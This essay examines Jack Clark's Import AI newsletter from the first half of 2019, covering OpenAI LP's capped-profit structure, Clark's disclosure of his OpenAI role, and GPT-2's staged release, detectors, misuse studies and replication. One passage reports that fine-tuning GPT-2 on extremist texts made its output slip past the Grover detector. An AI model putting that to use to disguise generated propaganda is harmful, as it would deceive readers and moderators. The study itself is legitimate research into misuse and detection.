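# Import AI, January to June 2019: GPT-2's staged release, publication norms and deepfake policy

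## Jack Clark's newsletter and his job at OpenAI

Import AI is a weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence research that Jack Clark writes and also posts on his website. In each issue he summarises a handful of new papers and explains why he thinks they matter. In the first half of 2019 his day job was policy director of OpenAI, a San Francisco research laboratory that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others had founded as a nonprofit in December 2015. Before joining OpenAI, he was a technology journalist at The Register and then at Bloomberg.

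In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, and held back the full version. In March it set up a profit-making company, and in June Clark testified to a congressional committee about faked video. He was therefore taking part in some of the year's bigger arguments about AI while writing a weekly commentary on the field. Anyone who uses the newsletter as a record of the period needs to know whether he was writing as a commentator or as an OpenAI employee, which he did not always say.

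### What went into an issue

Clark began *Import AI 150*, a fairly typical issue, with a paper on how AI might change society in stages, as computers and the web had done. He then covered a survey of camera systems that recognise vehicles, a program that finds the kissing scenes in Hollywood films, a Facebook study of bias in image recognition, a large collection of Arabic texts, and a tool for editing what people say on video. A typical item has a jokey second headline, a few paragraphs on how the system works and how well it did, and a link.

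Most items also have a paragraph headed "Why this matters", where Clark gives his own view. In his item on the Facebook study, Clark first reported that researchers had run photographs of household goods from 264 homes in 54 countries through six image-recognition systems, and that accuracy was about 10% lower for goods from the poorest homes than for goods from the richest. Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI, then argued that AI needed a new field of study devoted to testing finished systems, which he proposed to call "AI ablation, measurement, and assurance".

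Matthew van der Merwe wrote a section called "AI Policy", which appeared in thirteen of the eighteen issues from 134 to 151. Clark edited it lightly, and a standing note above it read "All credit to Matthew, all blame to me". Four of the eighteen issues had a section called "OpenAI Bits & Pieces", for news from Clark's employer. Every issue ended with a very short science-fiction story and a list of its inspirations. The story in issue 150 is an interview with a hacker who built a machine for generating sunsets, learns that other people have used it to make "murder-filters", and does not accept responsibility. Clark's list of inspirations for it included the arguments over "dual use" technology, and he was having those arguments at work too. The term means technology that people can use for both good and harmful ends, though Clark preferred the word "omni-use".

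A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a text. Given the start of a sentence, it produces a probability for every word that might follow. Adding one of the likelier words to the sentence and running the program again, many times over, produces an essay. GPT-2 works this way, from left to right. Google's BERT is also called a language model, but, as Clark explained in issue 146, it predicts a word from the words on both sides of it, which makes it better suited to analysing text than writing it.

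The parameters of a model are the numbers it learns in training. Each time the model predicts a word badly, the training procedure adjusts them slightly to make the right word more likely, and it repeats this across a vast quantity of text. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. OpenAI made GPT-2 in four sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. At four bytes each, they take up about six gigabytes, the size of a long film. The question of release mattered so much because training a large model takes a lot of expensive hardware, but anybody can copy the finished file.

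Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. Issue 144 covered two harmless examples: OpenAI's MuseNet, which composes four-minute pieces for ten instruments, and a Facebook system that lets the user control a person from an ordinary video like a character in a game. A deepfake is synthetic media that falsely shows a real person saying or doing something.

### Dating the issues

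The archive lists issues by number, but Clark's remarks in two of them are enough to date them all. In issue 139 he complained about a link that was dead on Sunday 24 March, and in *Import AI 140* he remarked that a promised set of photographs had still not appeared online "as of Sunday March 31st". He evidently finished issues on Sundays and published them on Mondays, which gives 25 March for issue 139 and 1 April for issue 140. Counting by weeks puts issue 134 on 18 February and issue 151 on 17 June.

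Clark does not seem to have skipped a week between issues 134 and 151, since events mentioned in three issues fit a count of one issue a week. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February, and issue 134 covers the announcement and the three or four days Clark had just spent arguing about it on Twitter. In issue 142, which the count puts on 15 April, he reported that an OpenAI system had beaten a professional team at the video game Dota 2 "this weekend", and the match took place on 13 April. In issue 151, he wrote that he had testified "last week", and the hearing was on Thursday 13 June. He also listed Father's Day, which fell on 16 June, among the inspirations for that issue's story.

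### OpenAI LP

OpenAI announced the new company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. OpenAI had said at its founding that it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its leaders now said it had to grow much faster than they had planned. The most dramatic AI systems had used the most computing power, and OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars in the coming years for cloud computing, AI supercomputers, and hiring and keeping good people.

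A nonprofit cannot sell shares, and an ordinary company's directors answer to shareholders who want a profit. OpenAI said it knew of no existing legal form that struck the right balance, so it created a hybrid called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could hold stakes in OpenAI LP and earn a return up to a fixed multiple, and anything beyond that belonged to the original nonprofit.

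OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set a lower multiple in later rounds. A $10 million investment could therefore pay at most $1 billion. If the stake would have paid $3 billion without the cap, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. If it would have paid $400 million, a fortyfold return that is very high by venture capital standards, the investor would still keep all of it.

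The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, came before their financial interests, even if they lost their entire stake. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes at one time. When investors' interests might conflict with the mission, only directors without a stake could vote, including on whether to pay investors.

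The cap drew most of the criticism. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News pointed out that early investors in Google had made roughly 20 times their money, so a cap of 100 times was hard to distinguish from no cap. The commenter also asked how OpenAI could plan on returns bigger than Google's while promising in its Charter not to concentrate power unduly. Brockman replied that OpenAI would create orders of magnitude more value than any existing company if it built artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work).

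That answers the first objection reasonably well if one accepts the premise. The cap would send most of the money to the nonprofit if OpenAI became worth a hundred Googles, but it would have no practical effect if OpenAI became only a very successful software company. So people who disagreed about the cap mostly disagreed about how likely artificial general intelligence was. The answer doesn't address the objection about power, on which OpenAI was asking people to trust the board. It arguably strengthens that objection, because the more valuable the technology is, the more it matters who controls it.

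OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had by then invested billions in OpenAI. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had the legal authority that OpenAI had described in 2019, but it could not uphold its decision against employees and investors with a great deal of money at stake.

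In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to convert the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and to end the nonprofit's control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it decided to keep the nonprofit in control. The recapitalisation followed in October 2025 and replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares, against about 27% for Microsoft. Under the 2019 terms the nonprofit was to receive everything above the caps and little below them. It now has about a quarter of the company, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises far enough. This is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but very probably worse if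 Brockman was right.

### Clark's own interests in the newsletter

Clark made his affiliation clear when he reported OpenAI's own announcements. He put them under the heading "OpenAI Bits & Pieces" and wrote them in the first person plural. In issue 142, when OpenAI was about to let the public play against its Dota 2 system, he told readers, "Wish us luck". He still wrote "we've released" in issue 161, when OpenAI put out a larger version of GPT-2 that August. He also kept advertising separate, and labeled a paid notice for a technology conference in issue 134 "Sponsored".

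Clark made his most careful disclosure in issue 147, on 20 May. Van der Merwe's section summarised a paper on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Clark. In the summary's first sentence, Clark inserted a note listing his own affiliation as "OpenAI / Import AI" and Hadfield's as the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and OpenAI.

The paper criticizes both of the usual ways to regulate an industry. It argues that public agencies react slowly and may lack the money and expertise to oversee advanced AI, while companies struggle to regulate themselves well and to convince others that they have. Hadfield and Clark proposed a market of private regulators, overseen by the government. The government would require each AI company to buy oversight from at least one regulator, and would license regulators on condition that they achieve results it sets. A regulator of self-driving cars,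 for example, might have to keep accidents below a target rate, but could choose how to do so. Regulators would compete for customers. Hadfield and Clark hoped this market would bring into regulation talent and money that a government department could not attract.

A regulator may be lenient if the company it oversees chooses and pays it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies were not strict. The licence is supposed to prevent this, since a lenient regulator would miss its targets and put its licence at risk. That works if the government can measure the result. Road accidents are easy to count, but it is much less clear what to count for a language model that people use for thousands of different purposes. Working that out would take the same technical expertise that the proposal assumes governments are short of.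 Van der Merwe called the idea promising but said such markets would need careful design to stay competitive and independent of the companies they oversee.

Disclosure was less consistent in other items. Two weeks before the regulatory markets item, Clark had covered an essay by the Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler, who argued that industry had too much power over the rules for AI. Clark added that many governments were unwilling to build up their own ability to evaluate the technology and "tend to defer to industry inputs". He did not mention that supplying such inputs was part of his job. In issue 146 he reported that the start-up Hugging Face had decided not to release its largest conversational model until OpenAI released the equivalent. He labelled this "Ethics in action" and did not remind readers that he worked at OpenAI. In issue 155 van der Merwe summarised an OpenAI paper on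 how AI companies might cooperate over safety, but only the label on a link showed that the paper came from OpenAI.

In February Clark apologised for a short issue because he had been away "participating in an OECD working group on AI principles". In May, issue 148 reported that the OECD's members, mostly rich countries, had adopted the principles, and van der Merwe welcomed them as an important step. He mentioned that an expert group had drawn them up, but the issue did not remind readers that Clark, the newsletter's editor, had taken part in that work.

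Clark does not seem to have been hiding his job at OpenAI. It was publicly known, and a regular reader would have picked it up from his use of "we". He was also open about the overlap between the newsletter and his policy work. In issue 157 he described the lectures he was giving to congressional staff as basically a condensed version of Import AI's central concerns. But someone who followed a link to a single item would often not have known that he worked at OpenAI.

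The real omission is OpenAI LP, which Clark did not mention in any issue from 137 through 156, in late July. Its absence from issue 137 proves nothing, since by the weekly count that issue went out on the day of the announcement and he would have finished writing it the night before. The first fortnight is also partly excused because issues 137 and 138 had no policy section, where company news of this kind usually went. The section returned in issue 139, but Clark did not mention OpenAI LP in it.

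The newsletter did cover similar subjects. In the same months Clark and van der Merwe wrote about a $750 million funding round for the Chinese company Megvii, Eric Schmidt's departure from the board of Google's parent company, and the ethics council that Google set up and scrapped in little more than a week. On 1 April, three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the newsletter's policy section described a legal agreement between Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory in London, which would give an ethics board ultimate control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. OpenAI LP was meant to answer the same question of who should control such a system inside a profit-making company.

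The lead item of issue 138 was about "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that simple methods with a lot of computing power have always ended up beating methods built on human insight. Clark wrote that if Sutton was right, the strategic landscape of AI research would probably reorganize around access to computing power. One week earlier, OpenAI had given much the same reason for needing billions of dollars.

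Clark did not explain why he left the company out, though an innocent reason is easy to imagine. Praise for his employer's new structure would have read as advertising, and criticism might have got him fired, so saying nothing was perhaps his least bad option. But readers who relied on Import AI for news of the field would not have learned from it that its author now worked for a company with investors.

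## How OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, less than four weeks before it announced OpenAI LP. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To filter out low-quality pages, OpenAI used only those linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3.

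GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word in text from the web. That text includes many translated phrases, summaries, and questions followed by answers, so a program that predicts it well has to learn something about translating, summarising and answering questions. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported results on tests for which GPT-2 had no special training. One was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. GPT-2 got 70.7% right, compared with a previous record of 63.7% and more than 92% for people. Its translations and summaries were much worse than those of specialised systems.

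Most of the attention went to GPT-2's writing. It could continue an opening passage in the same style for a page or more. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects that were common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but it could do badly on technical subjects. It repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that it had picked the published samples by hand.

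### What OpenAI withheld, and why

OpenAI published a technical paper, the smallest of the four models, and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the three larger models, the training data and the training code. Anyone who wanted the full model would have to collect a similar set of web pages, write the training code and pay for the computing. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could do this, but it hoped to limit how many would at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

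OpenAI named four kinds of misuse: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). People already did all of this by hand, so the worry was mainly that GPT-2 would make it cheaper. OpenAI also cited its Charter, where it had predicted that it would publish less because of safety and security concerns. It called the decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

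OpenAI's announcement gave "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason for not releasing the full model. Many headlines said that OpenAI had built a text generator "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in the announcement. According to The Next Web, OpenAI later said that it had not known the model was dangerous but could not be sure it was safe, and that it was more worried about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

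The headlines left out the uncertainty, which was most of the point, but OpenAI had made that mistake easy. It briefed selected journalists under embargo, in an email that mixed news about one system with an argument about publishing AI systems in general. Clark also made a claim about GPT-2 in particular, saying that OpenAI's testers had "quickly discovered it's possible to generate malicious-esque content quite easily", in an interview for MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019), excerpted by beSpacific. He was more careful elsewhere in the interview, giving the technology "one or two years" to mature before it could be used for disinformation, as Datanami (2019) reported. The phrase "too dangerous to release" stuck anyway. The Next Web, which had complained at length about the headlines, used it in November in *Remember that scary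 AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

### What Import AI said

Clark gave GPT-2 very little space in his newsletter. Issue 134, published four days after the announcement, led with underwater robots, and its title did not mention GPT-2. The news came near the end, under "OpenAI Bits & Pieces". Clark described the model there by repeating the opening sentence of OpenAI's announcement, which he had co-written with six colleagues. He added that the release included a discussion of the policy implications of publishing ever larger models, and that it had set off a "fairly significant and robust discussion". He did not mention that OpenAI had withheld the full model, the decision people were arguing about.

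Clark wrote at greater length about what the argument had been like for him. He said being "enmeshed in a tricky conversation" on Twitter had made him more sympathetic to articles about how heavy use of the site affects people's mental health. A subscriber who had missed the news would have learned from the issue only that OpenAI had a good new language model and that Clark had had a difficult time on Twitter.

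### Four releases in nine months

| Date in 2019 | Parameters (corrected) | Parameters (as first published) | Share of full model | Time since last release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 117 million | 8% | – |
| 3 May | 355 million | 345 million | 23% | 11 weeks |
| 20 August | 774 million | 762 million | 50% | nearly 16 weeks |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 1,542 million | 100% | 11 weeks |

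OpenAI's posts date the second release only to "May". File changes in OpenAI's *gpt-2* code repository suggest it was 3 May, which fits the post's mention of a conference "next week" that opened on 6 May. The third release came with OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019), the follow-up it had promised for the six-month mark.

The early parameter counts were wrong. OpenAI corrected them later and blamed "an error", without saying what it was. The likeliest explanation is the vocabulary. GPT-2 divides text into words and pieces of words. It has 50,257 of these, and it stores a row of numbers for each one, 768 numbers long in the smallest model. The older GPT had a vocabulary of 40,478. *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an online calculator, gives the smallest model exactly 124,439,808 parameters. With GPT's vocabulary the total would be 7.5 million lower, or 116.9 million. The same substitution in the other three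 models gives 345, 762 and 1,542 million, which are the figures OpenAI first published. So somebody had probably counted with the old vocabulary. The models themselves did not change. (The full model should really round to 1.6 billion, but everyone, including OpenAI, went on calling it 1.5.)

The plan to release the models in steps was also less settled than it later looked. In February OpenAI promised only a further discussion, although it wrote in its repository that it had released just the small model "for now". The term "staged release" arrived with the May update, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of the company's stance. In November, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) described the process as if OpenAI had chosen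 it at the start. Clark was the third author of this report, OpenAI's main account of what it did and why.

In May, OpenAI judged the 355-million-parameter model riskier than the small one but much less risky than the full one, and thought that many other groups could already train something similar. Releasing the models in stages let OpenAI watch what people did with a weaker model before deciding about a stronger one. But each model is only a modest step up from the last, so at every stage it is easy to argue that one more step adds little risk, and a series of such steps leads to the full model.

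### The partners

OpenAI used the intervals between releases partly to let outsiders study the larger models. By August it had four partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied what extremists could do with it. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detection, and the University of Oregon worked on bias. Some partners received a model, and others received an interface for generating text from one.

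According to the summary that Solaiman and colleagues printed, the agreements let a partner use the model only for approved research, barred it from passing the model on, and required it to report to OpenAI every four weeks. The partner also had to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it and could not publish without permission, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The partner took on unlimited liability and OpenAI only a small amount.

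OpenAI could therefore block the people evaluating its product from publishing their results, though only on safety grounds. That limit is weaker than it seems, because a finding that GPT-2 is good at something harmful could itself be called unsafe to publish. OpenAI did publish the Middlebury results, however, even though they gave little support for releasing the model.

### How believable readers found it

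In their first test of GPT-2, Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain had three sizes of the model continue a real *New York Times* article. They generated 20 continuations with each and picked the three or four most readable by hand. About 66% of readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible. About 75% found the two larger models' stories credible, which was statistically similar to the result for the real article. A separate comparison that OpenAI reported in August showed a wider gap, with 72% for GPT-2 and 83% for the *Times*.

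For their second study, in October, Kreps and McCain used 300 unselected stories from each model, because a spammer, unlike a propagandist with staff to choose the best samples, would want the whole process to be automatic. Each story continued the first sentence of a *Times* report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a simple program removed stray advertisements and similar text. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

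The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. On the questions' original four-point scale, the average rose from about 2.7 to just under 3. The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant. Some readers noticed absurdities, such as a story that mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, and many could not follow the logic, but nobody wrote that a machine might be the author. Kreps and McCain also found that people who spotted mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible overall.

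OpenAI wrote that the small gap between the top two models made it more inclined to release the full one. That is partly fair, since the 774-million-parameter model was already public and couldn't be withdrawn. But the study doesn't show that the two were equally good. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more respondents. The full model's best stories also scored higher, with 19 readers giving it perfect marks against 14 for the smaller one, and this would matter more than the average to someone who picks out the best samples. The largest jump in the study was from the 355-million model to the 774-million one, which OpenAI had released before these results came in.

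### How well detectors worked

In May OpenAI published a large collection of GPT-2's output so that others could build detectors. Its own first detector was deliberately crude, based on the frequencies of words and pairs of words. It distinguished GPT-2's text from real web pages with 88% accuracy for the smallest model and 74% for the full model, compared with 50% for guessing.

Those scores are for text in which GPT-2 chose each word at random according to its probabilities. Top-k sampling restricts the choice to a fixed number of the most likely words, such as 40. This avoids the occasional improbable word that spoils a paragraph, but it also makes the vocabulary less varied than a person's, and the crude detector's scores rose to 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the full one. Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 90%,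 so the number of candidates changes from word to word.

OpenAI built a better detector by further training RoBERTa, a relative of Google's BERT, to detect GPT-2's output. It recognised the full model's output with about 95% accuracy in a test of 5,000 web texts and 5,000 GPT-2 samples, each roughly 350 words long. Accuracy dropped below 90% for passages shorter than about 70 words, which include most social media posts.

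Accuracy also depended heavily on the training examples. A detector trained on the full model's top-k text scored 99% on more text of that kind but 50%, no better than chance, on text for which GPT-2 chose its words without restriction. A detector trained on the full model's nucleus samples scored at least 94% on all three kinds of text, though a forger could still generate text in some other way.

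Even 95% accuracy is of limited use when most posts are genuine. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them by GPT-2, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 9,500 of the GPT-2 posts but also flag 49,500 written by people, so only about one flag in six would be correct. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 9,990 posts correctly and 990 wrongly, which a team of moderators might manage. OpenAI said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. It recommended combining detectors with human judgement and other signals, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

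Clark had anticipated this difficulty in issue 134, in a comment more useful for understanding GPT-2 than anything in the GPT-2 note. Writing about a Google project on fake audio, he doubted that training ever-better detectors against ever-better generators "has an end-state that is stable".

### Training GPT-2 on extremist writing

The Middlebury researchers Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie fine-tuned four versions of GPT-2, training each one further on a smaller set of texts so that it picked up their subject and style. They used the manifestos of white supremacist gunmen for one version, speeches by the leader of Islamic State for another, and anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writing for the other two. They prompted each version with "The greatest danger facing the world today is", fed the last sentence of each answer back in three times, and joined the results, producing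 about 50 long samples per ideology.

The training worked fairly well. Each version quickly adopted the vocabulary of its sources, and when the researchers used software to sort the samples into four topics, the ideologies separated clearly. But one white supremacist sample attacked Christianity for several lines, apparently because one of the manifestos sets out arguments against Christianity to rebut them, and a jihadist sample changed subject to coloured edges on somebody's teeth.

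Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect. The researchers tried Grover, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that can write and detect fake news, and it missed most of the fine-tuned samples. But Grover almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so they argued that if it flagged even 1% or 2% of the posts from one network of accounts, an investigator would have good reason for suspicion. That argument holds only if the false alarm rate is far below 1%, and their sample was too small to establish that.

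The study shows that a small team could make GPT-2 imitate an extremist's vocabulary and themes. It does not show that the output would recruit anyone, because nobody had yet tested it on readers. The researchers also did not compare it with a propagandist's obvious alternative, copying and pasting the manifestos. Still, this was the most direct argument for caution in the evidence OpenAI collected, because anyone with the model's files can fine-tune it without asking OpenAI.

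### Whether anyone misused it

OpenAI announced with the final release that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had monitored public websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues reported that people there had discussed misusing GPT-2, but that the discussion had died down by mid-May. The researchers believed the February press coverage had prompted most of it. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. They discussed uses such as spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no sign that they were writing code.

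This is decent evidence about amateurs, who tend to discuss their plans in public, but very weak evidence about intelligence services or competent criminals, who don't. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this. They thought well-funded groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive for misuse, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Successful misuse would also be hard to spot, because readers would take the text for human writing and detectors would often miss it.

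The timing also weakens the conclusion. Until November the public had only the smaller models, and the 774-million-parameter version had been available for just 11 weeks. Seeing little misuse of weaker models is limited evidence about the full one. OpenAI's other reasons for finishing the release were stronger. People had found many good uses for GPT-2, including correcting grammar and completing code, and other groups had released larger language models since August, so withholding this one offered less protection than before. OpenAI also wanted to give the field an example of a completed staged release, which was a reason to publish the model regardless of the evidence on misuse.

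OpenAI judged the method worth repeating. Solaiman and colleagues credited the nine months with giving researchers time to study the risks and the public time to become more sceptical of what it read. They could not show that the delay had prevented any harm, because the record would look the same if nobody had wanted to misuse GPT-2. They also reported that each sharing agreement took a long time to negotiate and that OpenAI had no good framework for weighing benefits against harms before publication. The value of withholding the model depended on how far other groups had got with copying it, which OpenAI mostly failed to find out.

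## The dispute over publishing AI research

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 split people largely by profession. Many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was courting the press and damaging academic openness, according to CSET, a Georgetown University think tank on security and technology. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision because they wanted the field to start developing rules for risky research, even if GPT-2 wasn't especially risky. The two groups were partly answering different questions, since a person could believe both that withholding GPT-2 achieved nothing and that AI laboratories should get into the habit of considering whether to withhold their work.

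### Arguments for holding a model back

OpenAI's promise to discuss its decision again after six months made sense because a laboratory can publish a withheld model later but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. If it is unsure about the risk, waiting keeps both options open. But nobody is ever completely sure, so this argument applies to every model, and waiting keeps the model from people who would put it to good use. The argument therefore supports a short delay much better than a long one.

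Clark's own argument was about later systems. In August he told MIT Technology Review that if researchers built artificial general intelligence, they would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research. He said the AI field might not have any, so OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, a deep learning engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staged release of GPT-2 had done much good but agreed that it might set a useful precedent. Peter Eckersley, director of research at the Partnership on AI, called the staged release "a useful experiment". The Partnership is a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, and OpenAI was a member.

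Rehearsing on a model that is probably harmless is sensible, because mistakes would do little damage. But a fire drill works because everyone eventually learns that it was a drill, whereas OpenAI had told the public that its worries about misuse were real. If nothing bad follows, people may take the next warning less seriously. Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, made a milder criticism, applauding OpenAI's intent but questioning "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

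### Arguments for publishing

Some of the February critics were much blunter. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine learning research at Nvidia, told OpenAI on Twitter, "What you are doing is opposite of open", and accused it of spreading fear and obstructing other scientists. In a blog post titled *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University treated GPT-2 as an ordinary advance in a busy field.

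Anandkumar had a point about science, because other researchers couldn't verify OpenAI's test scores without the full model. The best reply came from a separate debate over whether conferences should require authors to submit code. John Langford of Microsoft Research opposed a requirement because he considered reproducibility "a value but not an absolute value", as Clark reported in *Import AI 137* (2019). His example was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which he thought well worth publishing even though others couldn't easily reproduce it. Nando de Freitas of DeepMind went further. He thought researchers might sometimes publish a paper but withhold details that would help people misuse the work.

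AlphaGo Zero is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the main obstacle to reproducing it was the cost of computing, and volunteers did build their own version by pooling home computers. OpenAI added a deliberate obstacle to that cost by withholding the full GPT-2 model. Still, the example shows that researchers already accepted results from rich companies that most of them couldn't check.

Hugh Zhang, then at Stanford, argued in an essay for *The Gradient* that society had coped with Photoshop because everybody knew about it and so learned that photographs could be faked. He argued that people would learn the same about text if GPT-2 were freely available. That is plausible, but people can learn that a model exists without downloading it, and the exaggerated headlines about GPT-2 probably did more to make people aware of fake text than releasing the model would have.

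Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate, told MIT Technology Review that large language models were the best available tools for detecting text that the same models had written, so withholding them slowed defenders more than people trying to copy the models. His best evidence was Grover, the Allen Institute's fake news generator. When its makers tested several detectors on Grover's articles, Grover was right 92% of the time and the best of the others 73%.

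OpenAI's results were evidence against Cohen's argument. Its RoBERTa detector beat detectors built on GPT-2 itself. The RoBERTa detector had to be trained on GPT-2's output, but OpenAI had already published plenty of that. So for detection, defenders needed samples from the full model more than they needed the model. Cohen's argument is stronger for other kinds of defence, because anyone studying how fine-tuning changes the text, as the Middlebury researchers did, needs the model itself.

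### Grover's release

In May 2019, the Allen Institute and the University of Washington faced nearly the same decision as OpenAI over their text generator, Grover. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, like GPT-2's, and cost about $25,000 to train. They published the two smaller versions and let researchers apply for the largest, much as OpenAI had done with its staged release. But unlike OpenAI, they started from the case for publication. They argued that keeping such generators private would leave people with little defence against anyone who built one, so they aimed to publish and saw caution as temporary.

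They also published their training code, which OpenAI had withheld. Within three months, this made it easier to copy GPT-2.

### The attempts to rebuild GPT-2

Huyen's main objection to the staged release was that the work was "very easily replicable". Several people tried to replicate it in 2019, and two of the attempts are a good test of her claim.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter model and would release it, deliberately defying OpenAI's strategy. He said the project took about 200 hours and less than €1,000 of his own money, using specialised chips that Google lent him. After talking to OpenAI and other researchers, he changed his mind and kept the model private. He explained that somebody would one day build something truly dangerous and that the field needed accepted safety norms before then, even if GPT-2 itself was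 not really the issue. Clark was making the same argument, but it was more persuasive coming from Leahy, who had been about to release the model.

Leahy's copy also never matched GPT-2's performance, although it had the same number of parameters, and he could not find out why. Someone working from the published paper could therefore build a model of GPT-2's size without necessarily matching its quality.

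Cohen and his fellow student Aaron Gokaslan did better. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release, they published a full-sized copy that performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard tests they tried. They had no experience with language models, but they collected their own set of web pages linked from Reddit, adapted Grover's training code, and used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free. They released the model because others could do the same and because they thought defenders needed it.

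Huyen was therefore right that outsiders could copy GPT-2, as OpenAI had expected, although it took them 27 weeks from the announcement. A stronger objection to the delay is that the well-funded groups that worried OpenAI most could easily have found the $50,000 to copy it sooner. The delay worked best against amateurs, but by OpenAI's account they weren't doing much.

The Brown model also shows how little one laboratory can do alone. Withholding OpenAI's training code lost much of its effect once the Allen Institute, which also took the risks seriously, published code that did nearly the same thing.

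### How the newsletter followed the question

Import AI returned to publication norms several times that spring, usually through other people's work. In *Import AI 135* (2019), Clark covered Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, which a group including the computer scientist Brent Hecht was developing. These licences would let developers publish software openly but forbid particular uses, such as surveillance or predicting crime. Clark liked the idea of giving developers some control but pointed out that malicious people would probably ignore the licence. That is true of spammers but less true of a company with lawyers and a reputation, and companies build a lot of surveillance systems.

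Issue 141, in April, reported pressure on researchers both to share more and to publish less. NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, was going to require authors to complete a reproducibility checklist and expected, but did not yet require, them to submit code. The code did not have to run, so companies could take part without exposing their internal systems. Clark thought this might narrow the gap between academic and corporate researchers. In the same issue, van der Merwe described a dinner at which the Partnership on AI and OpenAI had asked guests to consider publishing less. The guests played an AI company's review board deciding whether to publish a hypothetical advance with malicious uses.

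They concluded that a single laboratory can delay the spread of an idea but can't prevent it, and that risks are easier to reduce when a project is being designed than when it is finished. They also thought AI could learn from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw keep quiet until the software's maker has had time to fix it. The comparison is limited because no software fix can stop people believing fake news, so it is hard to say when the waiting should end. In a survey afterwards, respondents agreed that laboratories should have common rules but disagreed about what the rules should be. Some thought openness was generally best, some favoured review before publication, and others wanted to share risky work only within trusted groups.

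Hugging Face, then a small chatbot company, followed OpenAI's lead most directly by holding back its largest conversational model. It feared that the model would improve spam bots or enable "mass catfishing and identity fraud", Clark reported in *Import AI 146* (2019). But Hugging Face based its decision on OpenAI's rather than on any evidence of harm, and once OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, Hugging Face offered that model too.

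The same issue covered a workshop called CHI4Evil, where human-computer interaction researchers designed harmful systems to learn what could go wrong. Clark gave GPT-2 as an example of why this is useful and offered to help organise an "AI for Bad" conference.

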